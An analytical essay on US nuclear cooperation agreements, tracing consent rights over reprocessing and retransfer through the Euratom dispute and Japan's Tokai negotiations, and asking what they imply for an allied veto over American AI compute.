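# Consent rights in nuclear cooperation agreements and what they imply for an allied veto over AI compute

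## What a nuclear consent right is and how it works

In nuclear trade, a consent right is a supplier's right, under a contract or treaty, to approve or refuse a later use of what it supplied. The United States holds such rights under its nuclear cooperation agreements, which officials call 123 agreements after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. American firms cannot export a reactor or reactor fuel to a country without such an agreement. The Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists 26 in force, covering 50 countries, the authorities on Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear sites worldwide. A government that has signed a 123 agreement generally needs US approval before it separates plutonium from American fuel, enriches American uranium further, or passes American fuel or uranium to a third country.

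Some proposals would give allies of the United States a comparable veto over American AI compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. This would reverse the usual arrangement by giving weaker partners the right over the strongest one. Whether the nuclear record supports the idea depends a good deal on what a consent right attaches to and what the supplier can do when a recipient goes ahead without asking.

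### The fuel cycle, and why separated plutonium matters

Mined uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in ordinary reactors. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the uranium-235 share to between 3% and 5% for power-reactor fuel. The same process, carried much further, produces uranium for weapons. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched when the uranium-235 share is above 20%.

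In the reactor, the uranium-235 splits and gives off heat, while some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. After several years, the fuel no longer sustains the reaction well enough, and operators remove it. The Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) describes this spent fuel as about 95% uranium, 1% plutonium and 4% fission products, which are the fragments of split atoms. The fission products are so radioactive that nobody can handle the fuel without cooling and shielding, so the plutonium poses a fairly low risk while it stays in the fuel.

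Reprocessing removes that protection. *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2015) describes the standard method. Workers chop up the fuel rods, dissolve the contents in nitric acid at about 100°C, and mix the acid with an organic solvent in kerosene. Uranium and plutonium pass into the solvent, while the fission products stay in the acid. The operators repeat the mixing and settling until they have recovered most of both metals. The United States developed reprocessing during the Second World War to make bombs. A civil plant can blend the plutonium with uranium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, but the plutonium can also be used in a weapon.

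Once a state has separated plutonium from irradiated fuel, it needs much less time to turn it into finished metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates that making these parts would take one to three months from plutonium in irradiated fuel, one to three weeks from separated plutonium oxide, and seven to ten days from plutonium metal. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the bomb's other components. A government with a store of separated plutonium has therefore already done the slow part, and may have done it lawfully, under inspection, for its power programme.

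Few governments want to reprocess spent fuel. According to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023), only France and Russia were then reprocessing on a commercial scale, and most of the roughly 30 countries with nuclear power did no reprocessing. The American right over reprocessing therefore goes unused for most recipients, though it matters a great deal to the few that plan to reprocess.

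### What a recipient promises under Section 123

Section 123, which Congress put into roughly its present form in 1978, lists nine conditions for a nuclear cooperation agreement. Some of them depend on whether the recipient is a nuclear-weapon state under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 treaty that limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The treaty reserves that status for states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has nuclear weapons but does not qualify, because it first tested one in 1974.

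| Condition | What the recipient accepts | Does it bind recognised nuclear-weapon states? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on supplied items | Safeguards for as long as it holds the items, or material produced with them, even if the agreement ends | Yes |
| Full-scope safeguards | IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, as a condition of continued supply | No |
| Peaceful use | No use in nuclear explosives or for any other military purpose | Yes |
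| Right of return | The United States may demand items and produced material back after certain events | No |
| Retransfer | No transfer abroad or to unauthorised persons without American consent | Yes |
| Physical security | Adequate protection of the material | Yes |
| Enrichment, reprocessing and alteration | No such operation without prior American approval | Yes |
| Storage | Plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that Washington approved in advance | Yes |
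| Sensitive technology | The same conditions on material and plants that the recipient makes with supplied sensitive know-how | Yes |

Agreements for military cooperation follow separate rules. For civil trade, the right-hand column gives early evidence on whether consent rights depend on power or on supply. Congress required China, like Brazil, to get prior approval for reprocessing, so that requirement comes with the purchase. It did not require recognised nuclear powers such as China to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors or to return material after a nuclear test.

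The retransfer condition covers supplied material, supplied reactors and plants, and any plutonium the recipient produces using any of these. It applies inside the recipient's country as well as at the border, because the recipient may not pass any of these items to unauthorised persons. Shipping spent fuel abroad for reprocessing and bringing the resulting plutonium home both count as retransfers.

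The recipient needs prior approval for any enrichment or reprocessing, whatever the purpose or the level of enrichment. It also needs prior approval for any other operation that alters plutonium, highly enriched uranium or irradiated fuel "in form or content". This includes making separated plutonium into MOX fuel and, on a plain reading, cutting open a spent fuel rod to study it.

The storage condition gives the United States a consent right over the facility where the recipient stores plutonium that it received as plutonium or recovered from fuel. Spent fuel in a cooling pool does not trigger the condition, because its plutonium has not been separated.

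The statute requires a right to demand return in only two cases: the recipient explodes a nuclear device, or it terminates or abrogates an agreement for IAEA safeguards. Reprocessing without permission is not one of them. Individual agreements can add other triggers, as the one with the United Arab Emirates does.

The phrase "produced through the use of", which recurs through the statute, gives these conditions their reach. American consent rights cover plutonium that forms in American fuel, even in another supplier's reactor, and plutonium that forms in an American reactor running on another supplier's uranium. The same plutonium can therefore be subject to conditions from two or three suppliers at once, and governments keep track of which suppliers have claims on which material. The safeguards obligation is the only one that the statute explicitly extends beyond the end of the agreement.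 How long the other rights last depends on the text of each agreement.

A president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions after finding that the condition would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security. Exempted agreements are harder to get through Congress because they need a joint resolution in favour, whereas an ordinary agreement enters into force after a review period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, found no agreement in force that had been adopted as an exempted agreement, although Congress passed a special law in 2006 to waive some requirements for India.

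### How Washington grants consent

A 123 agreement requires the recipient to ask for U.S. consent. The United States answers later, under Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act, through what the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* calls a subsequent arrangement. This process covers several kinds of request, including requests to reprocess fuel or to send it abroad for reprocessing.

1. The Secretary of Energy decides, but only with the concurrence of the Secretary of State. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and nuclear exports. The State Department leads any policy negotiation with the other government over spent fuel or retransfers.
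2. If any of these four bodies thinks that the arrangement "might significantly contribute to proliferation", the State Department writes an unclassified assessment of the safeguards and peaceful-use assurances. It has 60 days, and in that time the Energy Department may not go ahead unless the President waives the limit.
3. The Secretary of Energy makes a written determination that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". Lawyers call this the non-inimicality finding.
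4. The department publishes the finding and a notice of the arrangement in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The arrangement cannot take effect for at least 15 days.
5. The Secretary sends the foreign affairs committees of both houses a report with the reasons for approval, then waits 15 days of continuous session, a count that stops during longer recesses. The same rule covers later retransfers of more than 500 grams of plutonium from the reprocessing. In an unforeseen emergency the President can cut the wait to 15 calendar days.

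Section 131 gives Congress no vote at this last stage, but the waiting period gives members time to object or legislate.

A request faces a further test if the reprocessing plant had neither handled power-reactor fuel before 10 March 1978 nor received American approval to do so by then. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the reprocessing will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. Their "foremost consideration" must be timely warning, meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before a non-nuclear-weapon state could turn the material into a bomb. For other plants, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions.

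A determined administration can find grounds in the law to approve or refuse a request. Timely warning is a demanding standard, because the IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb parts in one to three weeks. Inspectors would have to notice missing powder within days to leave the United States any time to react. On a strict reading, hardly any new plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state would pass. But Congress made timely warning the foremost of several factors, which leaves the two Secretaries room to weigh the character of the ally. It also added that nothing in the section is meant to prohibit reprocessing of American-supplied fuel "permanently or unconditionally". The law provides for timely consideration of requests, and for quicker handling where an agreement already sets out the terms.

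### Asking each time, asking once, promising never to

Under case-by-case consent, the recipient applies separately for each shipment or operation, and the supplier can refuse or delay each application. For a utility with a full cooling pool, a delay may be almost as bad as a refusal. The first approval under Section 131, in 1978, was a case-by-case consent that let Japan send a batch of spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing.

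Under advance consent, also called programmatic consent, the supplier approves a defined set of facilities and activities for years ahead, and the recipient works within those limits without returning for permission. Japan obtained thirty years of advance consent in 1988. India's 2010 arrangement covers only two new reprocessing plants, so a third plant for American-obligated fuel would need a new arrangement. The supplier formally keeps its consent right but gives up most of the bargaining power that came with each separate application.

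An outright promise not to enrich or reprocess differs from a consent right because it leaves the partner no approval to request. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to have no facilities for either activity on its territory. Some such promises are not legally binding. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) contrasts the binding commitments of the Emirates and Taiwan with those of Mexico and Vietnam, which made only political statements that they would buy their fuel on the international market. Section 123 itself does not require any country to give up enrichment or reprocessing.

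### What a supplier can do about a breach

If a recipient reprocesses American-obligated fuel without consent, the main remedy is to end supply. Section 129 of the act requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to any country that the President determines has materially violated its agreement. A nuclear test or a material violation of IAEA safeguards by a non-nuclear-weapon state has the same effect. The President has discretion over whether to make the determination and, as Kerr and Nikitin explain, may also waive the cut-off on non-proliferation or security grounds, though Congress can override the waiver by joint resolution.

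The other remedy is to demand the goods back, if the agreement gives that right for the breach in question. By then the recipient has stopped cooperating, but the supplier still depends on its cooperation because the plutonium is in the recipient's own building, under its own guard.

Neither remedy physically prevents the act. The supplier cannot lock the fuel or switch off a plant from abroad, and IAEA inspectors can detect and report a diversion but cannot stop it. A consent right therefore works by deterrence, and how well it deters depends on what the recipient still needs from the supplier. A country with American-fuelled reactors and no other source of fuel has a lot to lose, while one that can turn to other sellers has less. Four companies, from Russia, Western Europe and China, produce about 90% of the world's enriched uranium.

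### One reactor, one year

Take a non-nuclear-weapon state with a single 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs on American fuel. The IAEA Bulletin's *Lifecycle of Nuclear Fuel* (2019) gives the yearly discharge of such a reactor as about 40 fuel assemblies, containing some 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. At 1% plutonium that would be 200 kilograms. Figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials allow a check. Light water reactors with a combined capacity of 330 gigawatts discharge about 74 tonnes a year of elements heavier than uranium, and in typical spent fuel 82% of that is plutonium:

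74 tonnes × 0.82 ÷ 330 gigawatts ≈ 0.184 tonnes, or 184 kilograms per gigawatt each year.

The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kilograms, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture. Each of the forty assemblies in one year's discharge holds roughly 4.6 kilograms, so any two contain more than a significant quantity, and the full discharge contains about 23.

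The recipient needs no further permission to load the fuel, burn it and leave it in the pool. If it wants to reprocess the fuel at home, it needs approval, and since its plant would presumably be new, the timely-warning test applies in full. It also needs approval for the place where the 184 kilograms will be stored. Turning the plutonium into MOX fuel needs another approval because it alters the plutonium's form. Selling any of it to a neighbour would be a retransfer, which also needs approval.

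The recipient could instead send the assemblies to France. That requires consent to both the retransfer and the reprocessing, a report to Congress, and a waiting period after the report. The reprocessing site at La Hague has handled power-reactor fuel since 1976, so at least its older lines fall under the milder standard for existing plants. When the recipient wants its plutonium back, it must request consent again, because the shipment is 368 times the 500-gram threshold. For transfers of more than 2 kilograms, the Secretary of Energy must also consult the Secretary of Defense about theft and sabotage in transit. The plutonium then goes to the store and the MOX plant, as before. In an advance-consent agreement, the parties could settle the whole sequence in one negotiation.

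### Supplied goods and a partner's own capability

The country has to make each of those requests only because the fuel is of American origin. Suppose it instead mined its own uranium, enriched it in its own plant and burned it in a reactor of its own design, using no American technology. It would accumulate the same 184 kilograms each year, but the consent provisions of Section 123 would give Washington no say over them. The condition of full-scope safeguards does cover domestic activities, but it lets inspectors examine them without giving the United States power to forbid them.

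The Emirates' promise goes further. As the National Academies point out, it applies to all nuclear material and facilities under the country's jurisdiction, whether or not they derive from American supply. To gain access to American nuclear trade, the Emirates accepted a limit on what they might later build themselves.

A veto over supplied goods and a veto over a partner's own capability can look alike in a treaty, but countries obtain them differently. A supplier can make its consent right a condition of sale and keep the goods if the buyer objects. A country that wants a veto over what a partner makes for itself has no sale to refuse, so it must offer something else that the partner values enough to accept the restriction. The boundary between the two can also shift, because using wholly domestic fuel in a single US-supplied reactor is enough to give the United States a consent right over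 the resulting plutonium.

An ally that wants a veto over American AI compute could ask for a consent right of the ordinary nuclear kind, over the use of its own goods, if it supplies something the chips or data centres depend on. If it supplies nothing, it would be asking the United States for the sort of promise that the Emirates made.

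## 1954 to 1996: the United States writes consent into law and Europe resists

### Atoms for Peace and the first agreements

Until 1953 the United States tried to keep its nuclear technology to itself, but by then the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested nuclear bombs. That December, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the United States share civil nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, a policy he called Atoms for Peace. Congress authorised the policy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and by the end of 1955 American diplomats had negotiated 22 cooperation agreements.

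The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, reviewed these agreements in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). The 1954 act required a recipient to promise to keep safeguards on what it received, not to use it for atomic weapons, and not to pass it on except as the agreement allowed. The act did not require American consent for reprocessing, but most of the agreements still in force in 1978 did, because American negotiators had asked for it.

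In practice, recipients got consent easily. Greenberg's (2019) critical history of American policy, *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes a haphazard process in which recipients submitted a standard form and officials approved it "almost as a matter of course".

Washington could have set much stricter terms. In the 1960s American plants enriched practically all the reactor fuel sold outside the Soviet bloc, and American firms dominated the trade in reactors and components. A country that disliked the terms had almost no other supplier. But, as GAO notes, the United States mostly used this influence to promote nuclear power.

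The United States asked even less of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six West European countries had founded in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. The two sides concluded three linked agreements between 1958 and 1960, none of which gave the United States a general right to approve the reprocessing of American fuel.

The reason was probably political. Eisenhower's government wanted Western Europe to unite, and Euratom was one of the first institutions through which it might do so. Euratom also had its own inspectors for its members' civil plants, so American officials could treat it as a single partner that policed itself. A veto over reprocessing would have conflicted with that approach, particularly in France, which opened a reprocessing plant at Marcoule in 1958. The United States therefore chose not to ask Europe for the right when its control over supply was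 greatest.

### India's test and the sale of reprocessing plants

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in what it described as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor and a reprocessing plant that were not under IAEA safeguards. Until then, American policy had relied mainly on promises and inspections. After the test, Congress and successive presidents paid more attention to which countries could make bomb material.

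The test was one of several causes. Oil prices had risen sharply, more governments wanted nuclear power, and several advanced countries were planning to run reactors on plutonium. Suppliers had also begun to offer enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both technologies, and in the same period France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

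These sales showed that a recipient could avoid consent rights by switching to a supplier that did not insist on them. From 1974, American officials therefore tried to bring the main exporters under common rules, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 15 members agreed in 1977 to publish their guidelines, and the IAEA issued them in February 1978. The guidelines set conditions for exports but no common penalty for a recipient that broke them. Many developing countries objected that the guidelines entrenched the suppliers' control.

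President Ford linked reprocessing to the spread of nuclear weapons in October 1976, and President Carter went further in April 1977. Carter indefinitely put off commercial reprocessing in the United States, reaffirmed the ban on exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, and slowed the programme for breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. He also urged other countries to follow, and that year his government confronted Japan over its new reprocessing plant at Tokai.

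Few countries followed. West Germany, Japan and Britain had little uranium of their own and saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imported energy. Carter also proposed an international study of the fuel cycle, in which 66 countries eventually took part. The study ended in February 1980, and its report concluded that reprocessing posed no greater proliferation risk than other fuel cycles. The report was deliberately vague and nonbinding, but it left the American position with little international support.

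### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978, acknowledging that it "may involve adjustments by our friends abroad". The act gave Section 123 its nine conditions. Six were new to the statute, although American negotiators had already been asking for some of them.

The act changed consent rights in three ways. Every new agreement now had to require American approval for reprocessing, which had previously been negotiable. The right also had to cover other suppliers' fuel if the recipient burned it in an American reactor, which most existing agreements did not require. Finally, the President had to try to renegotiate the old agreements and apply the new conditions to material the United States had already delivered.

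Title IV, which ordered the renegotiation, set no deadline and no penalty for a partner that refused. But Title III, on export licences, barred nuclear exports to any country or group of countries that had not given the United States a right to approve reprocessing. Most partners had already done so, but Euratom had not.

Congress also offered an incentive. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (U.S. Congress, 1978) directed the President to propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium, enough for up to 100,000 megawatt-years of power, or roughly a hundred large reactors running for a year. It also directed him to seek a wider system of fuel guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted full-scope safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants. Three years later, GAO found that such assurances either had not materialised or were of little interest to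 other countries, because enrichment was no longer scarce.

The renegotiations also went slowly. In 1978 the United States had agreements with 25 countries, Euratom and the IAEA. By January 1981 it had revised only four, with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA. American officials had deliberately begun with the partners most likely to agree, but Australia and Canada still insisted on matching consent rights over what the United States did with their uranium.

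### The Euratom dispute

The act gave Euratom one month to agree to renegotiate. If it did, American exports could continue until March 1980, and the President could then extend the exemption a year at a time. Euratom refused, and American nuclear exports to it stopped.

The Europeans disagreed with Washington about reprocessing, and some had invested heavily in it. They also objected that the United States was trying to use domestic legislation to change a valid agreement that ran to the end of 1995. According to *Atomic rumblings*, a 1980s account of the dispute, Euratom's members felt that Washington was reneging on a binding agreement. The new conditions would also have applied to fuel that Europe had bought under the old terms.

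In July 1978 Euratom offered to "discuss" the agreements, provided the talks left reprocessing aside until the international fuel-cycle study was complete. The Carter administration accepted, and exports resumed. The State Department's rules counted even exploratory discussions as negotiations, so the administration could tell Congress that Euratom had met the legal condition. Euratom maintained that it had not begun to negotiate.

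From 1980 the trade depended on an annual waiver. Each year the President had to determine that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger national security. Carter issued the first waiver, and *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Bush, 1992) lists one from Reagan for every year from 1981 to 1988. By March 1995, when the White House (1995) notified Congress of Clinton's waiver, four presidents had made the determination a total of 16 times.

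These waivers made the threat of a second cut-off hard to believe. Reagan wrote in his *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President* (Reagan, 1986) that a disruption would end any chance of progress in the talks and cause serious problems in relations with Europe generally. The American government was certifying every year that carrying out its threat would damage its own interests. GAO had recommended in 1981 that Congress abolish the annual decision, arguing that it irritated the Europeans and might serve no useful purpose.

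### How Europe stopped needing American fuel

The United States had helped create its own competition in 1974, when it stopped accepting new orders for enrichment because its plants had no more capacity to sell. The suspension lasted almost four years and left most of the world's users without a known source of future fuel. Many of the customers went to two European consortia, Urenco (British, Dutch and West German) and Eurodif (led by France). By the time Congress passed the 1978 act, the shortage that had made American terms hard to refuse was ending.

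By 1981 the American enrichment plants were running at about 40% of capacity, and GAO reported that a worldwide surplus was likely by the middle of the decade. American companies now have at most a tenth of the enrichment market, which the United States once supplied almost alone.

Europe had its own reprocessing industry too. The 1995 agreement lists no reprocessing plants for the United States. For Europe, it lists annual capacities of 2,700 tonnes of heavy metal at Sellafield and about 5 at Dounreay in Britain, and 1,600 at La Hague and 400 at Marcoule in France.

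This history fits the view that consent rights depend on control of supply. The United States protected Western Europe militarily throughout the dispute, yet went 17 years without gaining a consent right over European reprocessing. But Europe was also able to hold out because its existing agreement had years left to run. A country with the same alternatives but an agreement about to expire might have conceded sooner.

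### From case-by-case review to an advance offer

Carter's officials had reviewed each reprocessing request separately. Reagan announced in July 1981 that the United States would not hinder reprocessing in countries with advanced nuclear programmes where it posed no proliferation risk. In 1982 his administration offered Japan and Euratom advance consent for carefully defined programmes. Euratom's response was understandably cool, since accepting American permission, even for 30 years, would have meant conceding that it needed permission.

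Smaller partners were more willing. Sweden and Norway signed the first agreements with advance consent, which took effect in April 1984, and Finland followed in 1985. The consent covered reprocessing at Sellafield and La Hague. For Sweden and Norway, it did not cover the return of the separated plutonium, so Washington still decided on that more sensitive step case by case.

Formal talks with Euratom on a new agreement began in March 1992, less than four years before the old one expired. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995) gives the European side of these talks. Early in 1994 the Commission asked the Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, for a waiver of the American consent requirements for the new agreement. He refused in June but promised flexibility. The European negotiators then tried to make the consent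 so broad and hard to withdraw that it would work like an exemption.

The Commission told member governments that Europe was "no longer dependent on the U.S. in the nuclear sector", but Europe still had reasons to want an agreement. European companies earned money by reprocessing spent fuel from Japan and Switzerland, and much of that fuel carried American conditions. If the agreement lapsed for many years, up to 10 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) of European business could be at risk, and perhaps a similar amount of American business. Europe also held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, of which about 31%, or 106 tonnes, was American-obligated. By this stage, American bargaining power came more from conditions attached to past sales, including sales to other countries, than from Europe's remaining need to buy American fuel.

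### The terms of 1996

The two sides signed in Brussels on 7 November 1995. The text, *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1996), permits reprocessing of American-obligated material, conversion of plutonium and manufacture of MOX fuel at any plant on Euratom's list. To add a plant, Euratom notifies the United States of the plant's capacity and confirms the safeguards and physical protection. The United States has 30 days to acknowledge the notice, and the acknowledgement may state only that the notice has arrived. The United States can raise concerns in consultations, but it cannot keep a plant off the list.

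The United States may suspend this consent, under conditions that make suspension very unlikely:

- It needs objective evidence of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in proliferation risk. The situation must be at least as grave as the examples in the text, such as a nuclear test by a non-nuclear-weapon member or a material violation of the NPT.
- Only the President can decide, after consultations at cabinet level, and the suspension must cover all the listed activities together. Washington cannot single out one plant.
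- Disagreement about whether reprocessing is wise is not a permissible reason.
- During a suspension, Euratom may treat an amount of material equal to its pre-1996 stock as still under the old agreements, which gave Washington no general say over reprocessing.

The European Commission described the consent as "de facto irrevocable", and that seems a fair reading.

American control was less one-sided elsewhere in the agreement. Euratom needs no approval to enrich American uranium up to 20% uranium-235, but enriching it further requires written agreement. For exports, each side gives the other lists of approved destinations. Transfers to other countries still need case-by-case consent, and any country that receives American-obligated items from Europe must have its own agreement with the United States. The Commission regarded the export arrangement as a major improvement, since the old rules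 had required American approval for each transfer.

The United States gained a general right of consent over reprocessing, which it had previously lacked, but it had already used that right to give its consent. It also gained a narrow power of suspension and an agreement it could present to Congress as meeting the 1978 act. Europe accepted the principle of American consent but kept almost all of its freedom in practice.

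American experts disagreed about whether this satisfied the law. GAO's *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996) concluded that it did. The words "consent" and "approval" do not appear in the relevant provisions, but GAO reasoned that phrases such as "may proceed" have the same effect, and that Section 123 prescribes no particular form. Greenberg argues that Congress wanted officials to examine each request when it arose, because nobody can judge proliferation risks 30 years ahead. He adds that an agreement that can grant the approval in its own text hardly differs from one that never required approval.

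GAO's argument is stronger on the wording of the statute, which does not say when consent must be given. Greenberg is more persuasive about the statute's purpose, because a government that approves everything at the start cannot easily respond if a partner later becomes less trustworthy, and the suspension clause covers only extreme cases. No court has settled the matter, and a federal judge dismissed a challenge to the Swedish and Norwegian agreements in 1985 as a political question. Congress then allowed Japan's broader advance consent to stand in 1988, which made it difficult to refuse Euratom something similar.

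The old agreement expired on 31 December 1995, before Congress had finished its review. Shipments of American nuclear material to Euratom stopped, as did transfers of American-origin material from Japan to Europe. The gap lasted until the new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996. The Commission had predicted that a short lapse would do European industry no major damage, another sign that Europe now depended little on American supply.

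### April 2026

The agreement's first 30 years ended in April 2026. Under Article 14, it then renews for five years at a time unless one side gives six months' written notice before a period ends. Neither side appears to have done so. Kerr and Nikitin still listed the agreement, with its automatic renewals, in September 2026. The current period runs to April 2031. The agreement no longer covers Britain, which left Euratom and brought its own agreement with the United States into force at the end of 2020.

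Because the agreement renews automatically, Washington has no regular occasion to reconsider its consent to European reprocessing. Even giving notice would not have ended that consent at once. The two sides would first have had to agree on which rights should survive, or go to arbitration if they could not. The whole agreement would have stayed in force until they agreed or the arbitrators ruled.

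## 1977 to 2026: Japan turns case-by-case permission into thirty years' consent

### What Japan had already signed

Euratom could refuse to renegotiate because its agreements gave Washington no general say over reprocessing. Japan had given Washington that say in 1968. Japan imported nearly all its enriched uranium from the United States until about the 1970s, and its 1958 agreement allowed reprocessing of American fuel only at plants that the US Atomic Energy Commission ran or accepted. The 1968 agreement let Japan reprocess the fuel domestically, but only after both governments made a "joint determination" that inspectors could apply safeguards effectively.

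*Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy* (Yamamura, Suda and colleagues, 2014) traces the history of this clause. It is an insider's account, written for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor built and ran the plant at the centre of the dispute. American negotiators explained in the 1960s that they wanted to judge whether safeguards would work at a Japanese plant, and both governments understood the clause as a technical test. After an amendment in 1973, the agreement ran until 2003.

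### Tokai, 1977

Japan began building its first reprocessing plant in 1971 at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. The plant could handle up to 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year. By the time it was nearly ready, India had tested a nuclear device and American policy had turned against reprocessing. In November 1976 the Ford administration asked for talks on the joint determination. The Carter administration then asked Japan to hold off starting the plant, which turned the determination from a technical test into a political decision.

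Japan complained mainly of unequal treatment. West Germany had also promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it was already reprocessing. American officials at first hoped to remove the difference by persuading Euratom's members to stop reprocessing. When Euratom declined to negotiate, Japan became the partner most likely to give Carter a result.

Carter wanted Japan to adopt co-processing, in which the plant produces plutonium mixed with uranium instead of pure plutonium. Nobody had shown that this worked on an industrial scale. Experts from both countries visited Tokai that summer and compared 15 ways of running the plant. They recorded estimates that the methods that mixed uranium or radioactive material into the plutonium would delay Japan's reactor projects by 5 to 14 years and add $240 million to $2.2 billion in costs. The Americans thought Japan could reduce these delays and costs,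 but their technical staff agreed that co-processing had many problems.

Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador, cabled Washington on 12 July that a long dispute could damage relations with Japan. Carter then ordered his officials to draft a compromise. Many accounts credit the cable with settling the matter, but Yamamura and colleagues give at least as much weight to the site visit. They are probably right, since Carter kept resisting an exception for Japan through August, by which time his officials had given up on a technical solution.

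The last disagreement was over the conditions for converting Tokai to co-processing. The Americans wanted Japan to convert the plant after two years *unless* both governments agreed that the method was ineffective. Japan would accept conversion only *if* both agreed that it was effective. The American wording would have let Washington force the conversion by withholding its agreement, while the Japanese wording let Tokyo prevent it in the same way. Carter gave way just before the final session on 1 September, and the plant started three weeks later.

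In return, Japan accepted several limits:

- Tokai could run by the ordinary method for two years, on no more than 99 tonnes of spent fuel.
- Japan would wait two years before building a plant to turn Tokai's plutonium solution into oxide powder. It had already paid a West German firm $5 million towards this plant.
- For the same period it would make no major move towards a second reprocessing plant and take no decision on using plutonium in ordinary power reactors.
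- It would research co-processing, and convert Tokai if both governments found the method feasible and effective.

Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, so 99 tonnes of it could yield about a tonne of plutonium, or more than a hundred of the IAEA's significant quantities. The cap therefore did little to keep weapons-usable material out of Japan. It was more useful to Carter in other negotiations. For example, American diplomats trying to stop India from reprocessing at Tarapur could point out that even Japan was limiting its reprocessing.

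One technical change lasted. Co-processing proved too difficult for Tokai, but Japanese engineers found a way to mix the uranium and plutonium one step later, as the solution became powder. In 1980 the two governments approved a conversion plant that used this method, and it began tests with radioactive material in 1983. If the Americans had not objected, Japan would have built a plant that produced plutonium oxide unmixed with uranium.

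### Permission by the batch

Tokai could not handle all of Japan's spent fuel, so Japanese utilities signed contracts with reprocessors in Britain and France. Each shipment needed separate American approval, under a procedure that officials called MB-10 after the application form. From 1978, each shipment also had to go through the Section 131 process. Mansfield called the repeated requests "rather embarrassing" for Japan in a declassified letter in the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018). The need for approval also created a financial risk, because Japan had agreed to pay 27% of the construction costs of the new European plants whether or not Washington let it use them.

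Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told a House committee that the United States had granted every Japanese request for permission. His testimony in *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* (Milhollin 1988) also describes how Washington used its consent right to set conditions. In the early 1980s Japan planned to ship about 250 kilograms of plutonium home from France on a freighter with one or two guards. American officials held up the shipment until Japan had arranged an escort of Japanese, American and French warships, with satellite observation.

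The permission for Tokai, meanwhile, kept running out. The two governments extended it in October 1979 and again in July 1980. Early in 1981 they raised the limit by 50 tonnes and extended the deadline by a few weeks.

Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the Tokai compromise for Carter, wanted to replace these repeated applications with approvals lasting for years. He argued that Japan and Western Europe would reprocess spent fuel whatever the United States did, and had come to see it as an unreliable supplier. Richard Holbrooke, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, warned that refusing to change policy would harm the alliance.

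Gerald Oplinger of the National Security Council staff disagreed. He expected the planned plants in Britain, France and Japan to produce several hundred tonnes of surplus plutonium by 2000. He also thought his colleagues underrated American leverage. The United States had consent rights over more than half the fuel that might go to the British and French plants, and nearly all the fuel for the Japanese one. Strict use of those rights would make the plants doubtful investments. On this view, a consent right can influence a partner's decisions years before any request arrives, because lenders and builders must plan for a possible refusal.

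Oplinger had some support in Japan. In 1980 a draft report from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute concluded that the country did not need a second plant, because Tokai could supply all the plutonium its reactor research would need for the foreseeable future. Carter allowed Smith to hold exploratory talks but noted that he might not want to go further. Carter lost the election that November.

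Reagan's government settled the argument in Smith's favour. In October 1981 it agreed to let Tokai run at its full capacity of 210 tonnes a year while the two sides looked for a permanent arrangement, and it stopped objecting to a second plant. The National Security Archive's *Reagan Administration Eased Back on Carter-Era Restrictions; Relations with Japan Prioritized* includes Mansfield's description of the American curbs as a "thorn in the Japanese side". Senator John Glenn, one of the main drafters of the 1978 act, opposed making an exception for Japan.

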